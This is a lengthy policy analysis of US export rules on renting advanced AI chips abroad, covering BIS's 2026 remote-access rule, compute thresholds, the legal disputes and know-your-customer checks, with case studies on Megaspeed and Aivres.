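The same episode also shows how much enforcement depends on the host country. Malaysia's cooperation makes the American rule much easier to enforce, but another government could decide differently. China is already trying to discourage compliance. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised measures to protect Chinese interests, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. A host with close ties to both countries may eventually face penalties whether or not it cooperates with the United States.

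The legal basis for controlling rented computing power is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS previously advised that providing computing power as a service was outside its rules. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. If a court took the same view, the US government could still control sales of new chips but might lose some control over how foreign companies use the chips they already have.

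Even if the rule stands, it addresses only some of a safety regulator's concerns. It restricts access for companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, but a Malaysian or American developer can train an equally dangerous model on the same chips without triggering it. Authority over hardware also doesn't cover clusters that use only Chinese-made chips and no American technology. Such clusters may become more common outside China if Huawei can make enough chips to export.

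European law has a similar limitation. It gives a developer with a large European business good reason to document its training and assess the risks, wherever it rents chips. The developer may have to notify the Commission before a training run ends, if it already knows the run will cross the threshold. But a company can train a model for its own use, or for a government, and never sell it in Europe. A fine of 3% of turnover also won't deter a thief who copies the weights.

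Governments with chip suppliers or large markets have the most influence over companies that plan to keep doing business. A shipment ban or a fine can change such a company's plans months before it starts a training run. Neither is much help against an operator that already has enough chips and is willing to take the loss. If that operator refuses to stop and the developer's government won't force it to, the host country can still cut power to the data center. If the host country also refuses, other governments are left with sanctions, sabotage or force.

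## How US export rules came to cover rented computing power

For most of the cloud era, BIS told companies that renting out computing power was not an export. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover commodities, software and technology, and a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as BIS wrote in guidance quoted by WilmerHale. BIS took this position in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

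Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that BIS also did not consider the cloud provider the exporter if a customer used rented computers to create controlled technology and sent it abroad.

This guidance predates the chip controls of October 2022 by years, and at first the two didn't conflict much. A year later BIS tried to stop Chinese companies from buying restricted chips through their foreign branches. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in effect since November 17, 2023, required a license to send advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. (D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China.)

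The wording clearly covered Alibaba buying chips for its own data center in Malaysia. It was less clear whether chips were "for" Alibaba if a Malaysian company owned them and rented them to Alibaba. Many companies assumed they weren't. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the biggest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to the size of their economies.

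### The AI Diffusion Rule and the guidance that followed

In its last days, the Biden administration tried a much broader solution. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 15, 2025 would have required a license to send the most powerful AI chips to any country. To keep this workable, BIS proposed three tiers of countries, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), and created exceptions for lower-risk buyers. Each customer's small orders were exempt up to 26.9 million TPP (the export rules' measure of chip speed) a year, which the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced chips.

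The rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A Chinese developer that rented computing power abroad to train such a model might have needed a license to bring the weights home. The rule exempted models with openly published weights, so it would not have covered many of the best-known Chinese models.

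On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it and would write a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The administration took a year and a half to replace the rule.

In the meantime, companies had only guidance. In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to a foreign cloud company could require a license if the exporter knew the chips would be used to train models for Chinese parties and that the models would support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning didn't clearly cover ordinary commercial chatbots. According to National Law Review, BIS also told exporters to look more closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. That is enough power for about 8,000 H100s, not counting cooling.

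Abandoning the Diffusion Rule left exporters unsure whether BIS had also stopped enforcing the 2023 license requirement for companies with Chinese parents. BIS answered on May 31, 2026. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, report that such companies still needed licenses, even for sites outside China. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026), BIS reasoned that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule and didn't depend on it.

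Under the May 2026 guidance, though, genuine data center operators did not have to stop using or servicing their chips if their activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would treat certain kinds of remote access to controlled technology as exports. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to *Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post by the data center contractor Introl. BIS had lobbied for it, but the bill had not become law when BIS issued its own rule that November.

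Unusually, the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, according to the press release from BIS (2026). WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. The rule calls AI "super intelligence", as a recent executive order requires. It took effect on November 19, so companies already have to comply, though BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

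### What section 744.24 requires

The main provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, is an end-use control, so whether a license is required depends on what the buyer will do with the chips. It applies to exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

It covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. High-bandwidth memory sold on its own is exempt. Exporters can normally ignore a small amount of American content in a foreign-made product, but not here, Morrison Foerster notes. A server built in Taiwan around controlled American chips is therefore covered.

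A company needs a license to ship chips if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to restricted companies. Under the EAR, being aware of a high probability counts as knowledge. A supplier can't protect itself by not asking. If a data center can't or won't provide information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier resolves the problem before shipping.

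Restricted companies are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or one of the 22 D:5 countries. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary counts because of its Chinese parent. The list also includes Russia, Iran, Cambodia and Burma, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The location of the data center doesn't matter as long as it is outside the United States.

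The 12 million limit applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use, however large the data center is. An operator with 100,000 H100s that rents 500 of them to a Chinese developer stays below it. The limit's application is less clear if three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300. The preamble to the rule refers to access for "an entity", while WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that restricted "companies" receive. A cautious operator would count all 900, which would put it over the limit.

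Splitting a large rental among several buildings doesn't avoid the license requirement if they are "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as one. The link can be digital, so the sites don't need a dedicated cable between them. This definition could cover an arrangement like Moonshot's reported cluster across at least two cloud providers, if the sites were outside China. But each provider might see only its own part of the cluster and not realize that it needed a license.

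An operator may also need a license long after its chips arrive. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 5,000 H100s for local customers, loses some of those customers and offers to rent 2,000 of the chips to a Chinese developer. BIS considers that change of use a transfer within Malaysia, so the company would need a license even though no chip has moved. According to National Law Review, suppliers that ship without a license must now warn their customers about this requirement. American companies that operate data centers abroad are not exempt.

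The control also covers indirect access. According to Holland & Knight, BIS includes cases where an unrestricted tenant uses the computing power to train models for a restricted company, to help train them, or to provide models to it. The last category is so broad that a Singapore start-up could bring its landlord under the rule by running a chatbot on rented chips and selling it to a Chinese company, even if the start-up trained nothing. The control covers inference as well as training, although BIS presents the rule mainly as a way to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models.

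Recommender systems are the main exception. A data center can provide any amount of computing power for tools that only rank, filter or suggest products and content, provided the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. This is valuable to online shops and to social media companies such as ByteDance. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommendations and cannot generate new content. The exception depends on someone being able to tell what a tenant's chips are doing, which is difficult from outside.

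Operators that served restricted companies before the rule appeared have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, and applying by then isn't enough. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

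### How much computing the threshold allows

BIS didn't translate the threshold into numbers of chips, but the calculation is simple. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them are just enough to exceed 12 million:

758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656

The National Law Review worked out similar figures for newer hardware. Nvidia often sells its Blackwell chips in cabinets of 72, so a few cabinets are enough to require a license.

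| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Cabinet of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Cabinet of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The new threshold is less than half the 26.9 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy each year without a license. But it concerns only access by restricted companies, while the Diffusion Rule limited purchases by all kinds of customers, so the new rule isn't stricter for everyone.

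What a developer can do with 758 H100s depends on how long it keeps them. At 16-bit precision, an H100 can perform about 9.9×10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. If the chips run at 40% of that speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they perform:

758 × 9.9×10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8×10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 2.3×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

That is well below the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the same threshold as the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. The table compares a cluster at the BIS threshold with three reported rentals or plans, assuming 16-bit numbers and 40% of peak speed. It also assumes that INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia are B200s.

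| Cluster | Multiple of BIS threshold | FLOP in 90 days | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 758 H100s | 1 | 2.3×10<sup>24</sup> | 13 months | More than 10 years |
| INF Tech: 2,300 B200s | 7 | 1.6×10<sup>25</sup> | 8 weeks | 18 months |
| Tencent: 15,000 B200s | 45 | 1.0×10<sup>26</sup> | 9 days | 12 weeks |
| ByteDance's plan with Aolani: 36,000 B200s | 108 | 2.5×10<sup>26</sup> | 4 days | 5 weeks |

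A cluster at the threshold can't train anything close to the largest models of 2026. Even in a nine-month run, about the longest that makes sense, it would reach only about 7×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. It could reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a little over six months if it trained with 8-bit numbers, which H100s process about twice as fast. TPP doesn't reflect this difference because it multiplies speed by bit length.

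The threshold isn't trivially small, however. In about five months, 758 chips could supply the chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for V3. V3 was impressive when DeepSeek released it at the end of 2024, and a developer could probably match it with less computing power today. If methods keep improving at the rate Egan cites, a 7×10<sup>24</sup> run in two years would achieve about what a run of nearly 6×10<sup>25</sup> does now. BIS would have to lower the threshold regularly to keep restricting the same capabilities.

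Setting the threshold far below the size of a frontier cluster makes the rule harder to evade. If the threshold were 50,000 H100s, a developer could stay under it by renting 40,000 from each of several operators and moving work between them. At 758, a developer would need about 70 separate rentals to get the 53,000 H100s required for a run as large as Grok 4's. If it connected the sites to work on one model, they would probably count as linked. The disadvantage is that many companies will need licenses for fairly ordinary services.

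### Licenses for chips sent to five countries

The November rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries. The requirement is meant to stop diversion, the illegal movement of chips to forbidden users, so it applies no matter who the data center's customers are. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman.

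Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. This exemption doesn't affect section 744.24, so an American cloud company in Johor can import chips without a license but needs one to rent more than the threshold amount to a Chinese developer. The table shows how the two requirements combine.

| Shipment | License because of the country? | License because of the customer? |
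|---|---|---|
| 300 H100s to a Malaysian company with only Malaysian customers | Yes | No |
| 10,000 H100s to an American company's site in Malaysia, with no restricted customers | No, if the supplier reports | No |
| The same shipment, with 1,000 H100s for a Chinese developer | No, if the supplier reports | Yes |
| 15,000 B200s to a Japanese company that will rent them to Tencent | No | Yes |

A small Malaysian cloud company needs a license for even a few hundred chips, while Microsoft or Google can bring in thousands for the same kind of customer. BIS can justify this difference if it trusts American companies more to track their chips, or on the grounds that it can punish them more easily. But the difference also helps American cloud companies compete with local ones, whether or not BIS intended that.

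### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale argues that the November rule seems to stretch that law by regulating both the export of chips and a service that foreign companies provide. BIS advised for years that providing computing power isn't an export. If that's right, it's not obvious how BIS can require a license for it.

BIS has a fairly strong legal case when a supplier ships new chips, because the chips cross a border and export controls have long taken account of what a buyer plans to do with a product. The 2009 guidance addressed whether a cloud company exports anything to its customer, not whether someone may send chips to that cloud company. A court could therefore accept the guidance and still uphold this part of the rule. Legal 500's article similarly argues that the rule narrows BIS's old position without completely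 overturning it.

The case is harder to make for chips already in place. The EAR define a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user, so BIS can argue that taking on a Chinese tenant is such a change. An operator could answer that it is still the user of its own chips and the tenant only buys a service. BIS's guidance would support that answer.

BIS has the least legal support for the 90-day requirement. An operator that keeps serving the same Chinese customer on the same chips isn't shipping anything or changing how it uses them. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition the license would lift. The threatened penalty avoids some of this problem, because BIS can restrict future chip shipments to the operator without proving that the existing rental was illegal.

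The Remote Access Security Act further complicates BIS's position, because BIS had less reason to ask Congress for this authority if it already had it. Agencies sometimes support legislation to remove doubt about powers they believe they have, and the bill's failure to become law doesn't settle what the 2018 act allows. Still, an operator challenging the rule would certainly bring up the bill.

### Whether renting was already illegal

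BIS claims that some of these rentals have required a license since 2023. According to the preamble, the old "for an entity" requirement, in section 744.23 of the EAR, "is not, and has never been" limited to shipments that a Chinese company receives. BIS says the requirement also covers chips that such a company buys through someone else, or chips in a data center where the company is the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. BIS wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

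Suppose an operator in Singapore bought 10,000 H100s in 2024 and the supplier knew that a Chinese developer would use 6,000 of them. The sale was legal under the usual reading of the rules at the time, but it needed a license under BIS's reading. If the Chinese developer had used 4,900 chips, the 50% test wouldn't have applied, although 4,900 is more than six times the new threshold.

The word "for" allows BIS's interpretation. If a Chinese company asks an operator to order thousands of chips, commits to renting them for years and uses nearly all of them, it is natural to say the operator bought the chips for that company. BIS could reasonably worry that companies were using the operator's name on the invoice to get around a rule about who may have the chips.

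The specific 50% test is much harder to find in the words "for an entity". Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review mocks them. Other law firms describe the earlier law differently from BIS. Legal 500's article says export controls did not prevent data centers from offering this kind of access, while Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says they "arguably did not prevent" it.

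BIS also weakens the claim by calling the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that it goes further than they did. The description is still compatible with the claim, because section 744.24 covers many rentals below 50% that even BIS doesn't say were illegal before. But if renting most of a data center to a Chinese company had clearly been illegal since 2023, BIS had several chances to tell the industry. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS told genuine operators that they could keep using their chips as long as they were following the EAR.

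Nvidia seems to have prepared for this interpretation by capping Chinese customers' share of a data center's business at 49%. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* dates the cap to early November. An operator that kept to the cap would probably pass the 50% test, although a share of business isn't quite the same as a share of computing power. But the cap wouldn't protect the operator from section 744.24, because even at a site with 2,000 H100s, a 49% share is over the new threshold.

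The dispute matters most for operators and suppliers involved in large rentals before November 2026. A company that reports itself accepts BIS's interpretation and admits a violation, but if it stays silent, it may face a worse penalty if BIS investigates and a court agrees with the agency. BIS may also look less favorably on the silent company's application for a license to continue.

### Chips inside the United States

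Section 744.24 doesn't apply to data centers in the United States. A chip sent from an American warehouse to a data center in Texas hasn't left the country, and the EAR's definition of an in-country transfer covers only foreign countries. As National Law Review points out, the rule's text therefore doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents computing power in the United States. The company could in principle rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without a license under section 744.24, but it would need one for the same rental in Johor.

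This may partly reflect the limits of export law. BIS would have difficulty describing a chip that never leaves Texas as an export, particularly after advising that access over a network wasn't one. The Remote Access Security Act might have closed this gap by regulating access to the chip rather than its movement.

The gap is also less dangerous than it first appears, because American authorities can demand records from a data center in Texas, send investigators and get a court order to disconnect a customer without another government's help. But those powers are useful only if someone notices the rental, and section 744.24 doesn't require American data centers to report one. If the government is worried about China getting a powerful model, it matters little whether the developer trained it in Texas or Malaysia.

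### How BIS will decide on licenses

BIS promises to consider each application under section 744.24 case by case. This favors applicants more than a presumption of denial would, but BIS doesn't state which factors it will weigh. An operator might offer to limit the size of the rental, give American inspectors access or keep a Chinese tenant from training large models, but it can't know which of these would improve its chances.

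In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security set conditions for case-by-case review of exports of H200-class chips to China. A supplier that wants to sell H200s to a company in China therefore has a list of requirements to work from, but an operator that wants to rent that company the same chips in a Malaysian data center doesn't. This is odd, since the American government has more influence over the chips in Malaysia, where an American or allied operator can still disconnect the customer.

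Flexible review lets BIS treat a Chinese bank that uses a thousand chips to detect fraud differently from a developer planning a frontier model. It also avoids detailed criteria, which might help applicants design deals that meet the requirements on paper while defeating their purpose. But officials can use this flexibility to favor particular companies or to use licenses as leverage in trade talks with China, and outsiders would have trouble noticing because the licenses are generally confidential.

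Delay can have the same effect as a refusal. ByteDance and Alibaba received neither an approval nor a denial for the H200s they wanted in Southeast Asia. If BIS also leaves existing operators' applications undecided, those operators will reach February 17 without a license and have to choose between dropping their Chinese tenants and risking their future chip supply.

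## Finding out who the customer is

The November 2026 rule works only if somebody knows who is renting the chips. To find out, suppliers and data center operators have to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a practice borrowed from banking. These checks establish who a customer is and who owns or controls it.

### A check from start to finish

Suppose a company in Singapore wants to rent 2,000 H100s for a year from an operator in Malaysia. The operator first verifies the company's identity by comparing its papers with the official register, visiting or otherwise confirming its address, and checking that the person signing is authorized to act for it. These checks expose invented companies but reveal little about real ones. Kok and Latiff report in *Nvidia fallout throws spotlight on Southeast Asia's AI boom* that, in February 2025, Singapore said companies with operations there accounted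 for 22% of Nvidia's chip sales, while only 1% physically arrived.

The operator then follows the ownership upward until it reaches the ultimate parent. How it counts the shares matters. BIS's Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extends the restrictions on companies on the Entity List, the US export blacklist, to any company they own by half or more, directly or indirectly, as Tewarie (2025), in *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications*, explains. Two listed companies with 30% and 25% together own 55%, so the rule covers the company they share. In a chain, each link counts separately. If a listed company owns 60% of a holding company that owns 70% of the tenant, the rule covers the tenant, even though the listed company's economic share is only 42%:

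0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42

Under the Affiliates Rule, an exporter that can't determine the ownership has to resolve the question or apply for a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended the rule for a year that November. It has since extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, according to PRIA's *U.S. Blacklists 32 Firms from China, India Over Security Fears*. During the suspension, a listing generally doesn't cover subsidiaries that BIS hasn't named.

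Someone can control a company without owning shares in it. A lender may be able to take over the business, or the person who runs it may have no formal position, so the operator also has to ask who makes the decisions.

Next, the operator asks whether the company will use the chips itself or rent them to others. Reselling is legitimate, but the operator deals only with the reseller, and intermediaries can hide an end user even when every document is genuine. The operator therefore needs a contract that requires the reseller to check its own customers and share the results.

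The source of a customer's money may show who controls it when the ownership papers don't. At CoreWeave's old price of $2.23 an hour per GPU, renting 2,000 H100s for a year would cost about $39 million. If a new company with little capital offers to pay that in advance, the operator should find out who is providing the money.

The size of the order determines how thorough the check has to be. The operator should add up orders from companies with the same parent, since several small rentals can together exceed the November rule's threshold. It also has to keep its records and repeat the check if the customer's ownership changes. It needs an authority it can report suspicions to, and it must be willing to turn the customer away, which is hard for a company that may have borrowed heavily on the expectation of a few large tenants.

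### What banks have that cloud companies lack

Banks have identified their customers for decades under detailed rules. The table compares the duties of US banks with those of foreign data centers that use advanced US chips.

| Step | US bank | Foreign data center with US chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Identifies anyone who owns at least 25% of a company, and one person who controls it | Checks for direct or indirect ownership or control from China and other restricted countries |
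| Size | Reports cash transactions above $10,000 | Needs a license to give restricted companies more than about 758 H100s |
| Suspicious customers | Reports them to a Treasury agency, generally within 30 days | Has no comparable reporting system |
| Supervision | Undergoes regular examinations | May receive an end-use check from BIS if the host country agrees |

Banks can also rely on each other to some extent. A transfer usually has a bank at each end, and both banks have to know their customers. US law lets banks share certain suspicions with each other, protects them from lawsuits when they report a customer, and forbids them to tell the customer about the report. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to broadly common standards. If a cloud company in Thailand turns away a customer who then goes to a competitor in Malaysia, the Malaysian company has no comparable network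 to consult.

Even with these advantages, banks often fail. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to US charges over its money-laundering controls and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Compute providers do have one advantage over banks, which is more time to question a customer and disconnect it. Money can pass through many accounts in a day, while training a large model takes thousands of chips for weeks.

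### How the idea became a US rule

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that compute providers verify who their customers are. The US government would set a threshold meant to cover only frontier developers, and adjust it as the technology changed. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim thought this could be more precise than chip export controls, because a provider can limit how much compute a customer uses and cut off its access at any time.

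BIS proposed its own version on January 29, 2024. US cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, including the people who own or control a company, and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Part of the legal basis was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. BIS hadn't issued a final rule by the time President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and it doesn't appear to have issued one since.

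*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) proposed a larger role for providers. Besides keeping records, providers could protect their customers' models, verify what customers claimed to be doing and enforce the law by withdrawing access. Heim and colleagues argued that providers could do some of this with information they already had, such as bills and chip counts, without looking at a customer's data.

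The November 2026 rule covers mostly different companies from the 2024 proposal. The proposal applied to American cloud providers and their resellers, so it would have missed an independent Malaysian company with its own Nvidia chips. The November rule covers that company because of its chips, but it leaves out data centers in the United States.

The seller of the hardware also bears much of the burden. To show that it had no knowledge of a prohibited use, an exporter must obtain information about the data center's own customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. According to National Law Review, BIS wants those checks to cover ownership and control so that companies can't avoid the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

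A data center's refusal to answer counts against the exporter, so operators that want more chips have a strong incentive to cooperate. An honest operator that can't get an answer from its tenant also risks losing its chip supply.

The rule is less clear about how much Chinese ownership matters. Most law firms describe a license requirement that depends on where a company's headquarters or ultimate parent is located. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes it as also covering companies that Chinese investors own or control. If a Chinese fund holds 30% of a Singapore start-up and no one has a majority, the data center should discover the fund's stake, but lawyers may disagree about whether it makes the start-up a restricted customer.

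In a 2026 report, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, had also recommended stricter checks on customers' identities and on who owns the companies that rent the chips, according to ServerNews.

### Nvidia's own conditions

Nvidia can impose conditions on data center operators without waiting for a government, because few of them can do without its chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia demands that at least 51% of their business come from non-Chinese companies. To comply, operators have to know which of their customers are Chinese, but they can keep all of them if they find enough other business. DayOne, for example, gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance. If the condition applied to DayOne's total revenue, the company could meet it by raising its other sales to about 2.3 times their current level, without renting any less to that customer.

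A percentage limit also allows more Chinese use at larger sites. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 65 times BIS's threshold. The condition therefore makes an operator less dependent on Chinese customers but doesn't prevent those customers from training a large model. Ko writes in *Jensen Huang scandal shakes Southeast Asia's data centers* that Nvidia has since reportedly gone further and suspended server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

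Nvidia already asked about end customers for commercial reasons. Companies that wanted to join its cloud partner program usually had to show that they had large customers waiting, according to Báo Mới's *Gần 12 tỷ USD đơn hàng chip Nvidia và mạng lưới*, a Vietnamese account of Wall Street Journal reporting. That evidence can identify the end customers, but Nvidia could use it to allocate scarce chips without asking whether those customers should have access to them.

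The ownership checks in Nvidia's partner program are harder to assess. IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* reports that RiCloud AI, a California company linked to a Shenzhen-based group, became a partner about ten weeks after it was incorporated. Nvidia didn't publicly explain how it had checked the company. None of this shows that RiCloud did anything wrong.

### What checks on Megaspeed could have found

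Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, was also an Nvidia partner. It began in 2015 as 7Road International, a spinoff of a Chinese gaming business, and took its current name in March 2023, when Huang Le Limited became its owner. That November, a newly formed Singapore company, Swiftdata, became its sole owner. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* found that official records list Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, as the only director of both companies. His directorship doesn't establish who owns Swiftdata.

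A list of directors wouldn't have shown who ran Megaspeed. Alice Huang was a director only from March to November 2023, but Singapore's home affairs ministry describes her as chief executive, chairperson and a key controller at the time of its investigation, which began in February 2025. Police later gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore, after assessing that she had provided inaccurate information to play down her role. They did not find enough evidence that she had committed an offense over possible false declarations.

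Published figures for Megaspeed's business measure different things. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, enough to buy roughly 66,000 B200s at the price per chip in Aolani's plan. Documents seen by the Wall Street Journal describe nearly $12 billion of orders that Megaspeed arranged for companies in China from March 2024 to June 2025, but they don't show how many chips arrived. Ko cites $13.3 billion of related contracts identified by Reuters. Adding these figures together could count a single shipment three times.

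Megaspeed's most important known customer was Alibaba. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, according to an unnamed person cited in a Reuters report that The Business Times carried as *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. The person said such payments are common in the industry. The Financial Times reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix had pledged its whole business to Apex as collateral. Corporate filings confirm that Apex has a security interest in Speedmatrix but don't disclose its size.

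A thorough check of Megaspeed's financing might therefore have revealed more than a check of its share register, because Alibaba didn't need to own the company to have considerable influence over it. But under the usual reading of the rules at the time, Alibaba could legally rent the chips, so discovering that it was the tenant wouldn't necessarily have stopped a sale.

The US is investigating a different suspicion, that Megaspeed moved restricted chips into China. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the Commerce Department opened the case in 2024 after its monitoring systems flagged suspicious activity. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for sales records. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singapore police. The Justice Department then took over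 the criminal investigation.

Nvidia's ban on Megaspeed may have had gaps. *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState, quotes Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, as saying that Megaspeed kept buying chips after the ban. McGuire has also asked whether the ban covered the subsidiaries Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. A supplier that bans one company by name also has to find that company's affiliates and the server makers that might sell to them.

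Singapore police are still investigating Megaspeed and six people over possible false declarations about the purchase of servers. None of the six has been in the country since the case began. Singapore complained in November that Washington had given it only limited help despite repeated requests. A private data center is unlikely to do better at getting evidence about a customer when two friendly governments with police powers struggle to share it.

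On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed, five related companies and Apex to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they could divert advanced chips to unauthorized users, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. The listing is an administrative decision rather than a criminal conviction. Neither the United States nor Singapore had then announced charges against Megaspeed, which says it complies with the law. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex a mistake and says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

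Because BIS has suspended the Affiliates Rule, it had to name the subsidiaries one by one. The seven companies it named are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and it left out a Megaspeed subsidiary in Indonesia. The omission matters less for advanced chips than for other goods, because the November rule separately requires a license to send such chips to Indonesia.

Bloomberg's *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* has since reported that companies installed restricted Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data center linked to Huang and Megaspeed. Bloomberg traced a serial number to the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte, which declined to name the original buyer. It isn't clear how the hardware reached China, and the report doesn't establish that Megaspeed sent it. To find out, investigators would need sales records from every company that handled the hardware.

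### Aivres and its Chinese parent

Aivres, the server maker in ByteDance's plan with Aolani, raises a similar problem further up the supply chain. The California company was formerly called Inspur Systems. Court filings describe it as an indirect subsidiary of IEIT Systems, part of the Chinese server group Inspur. The United States put Inspur Group on the Entity List in 2023 and added some of the group's subsidiaries in 2025, but not Aivres.

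The New York Times' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips* is based on thousands of shipment records, along with corporate documents and contracts. It found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia from April 2024 through February 2026, including more than $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips and other Nvidia equipment. The buyers included Megaspeed and companies that serve Alibaba and ByteDance.

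These sales weren't necessarily illegal. US law prohibits buying restricted technology on behalf of a listed company, but an unlisted subsidiary may do business for itself. Investigators would have to establish who Aivres was acting for, and a shared parent doesn't prove that. The New York Times reported that federal officials had begun an inquiry, though four of them said its status was unclear. Aivres and Inspur did not respond to the newspaper.

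The Affiliates Rule might have made this easier, but the result would depend on which Inspur companies are on the list and how much of Aivres each of them owns. Inspur holds about a third of Aivres's parent, according to PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up*, and that stake alone wouldn't reach the rule's 50% threshold.

The New York Times also traced servers from Inspur's wider network to a Malaysian electronics company, which has shipped unlabeled servers to a Chinese firm called Maginfra. Some cost about as much as advanced AI systems, but the records don't identify the chips, so they don't show that the servers contained restricted Nvidia chips.

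Aivres also supplied the servers for INF Tech's rental in Indonesia. PC Gamer, summarizing the Wall Street Journal, writes that Aivres helped the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat sign INF Tech as a customer before Indosat bought the servers for about $100 million. PC Gamer also says the servers went to China, but other accounts put them in Indonesia. Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement complied with the rules then in force.

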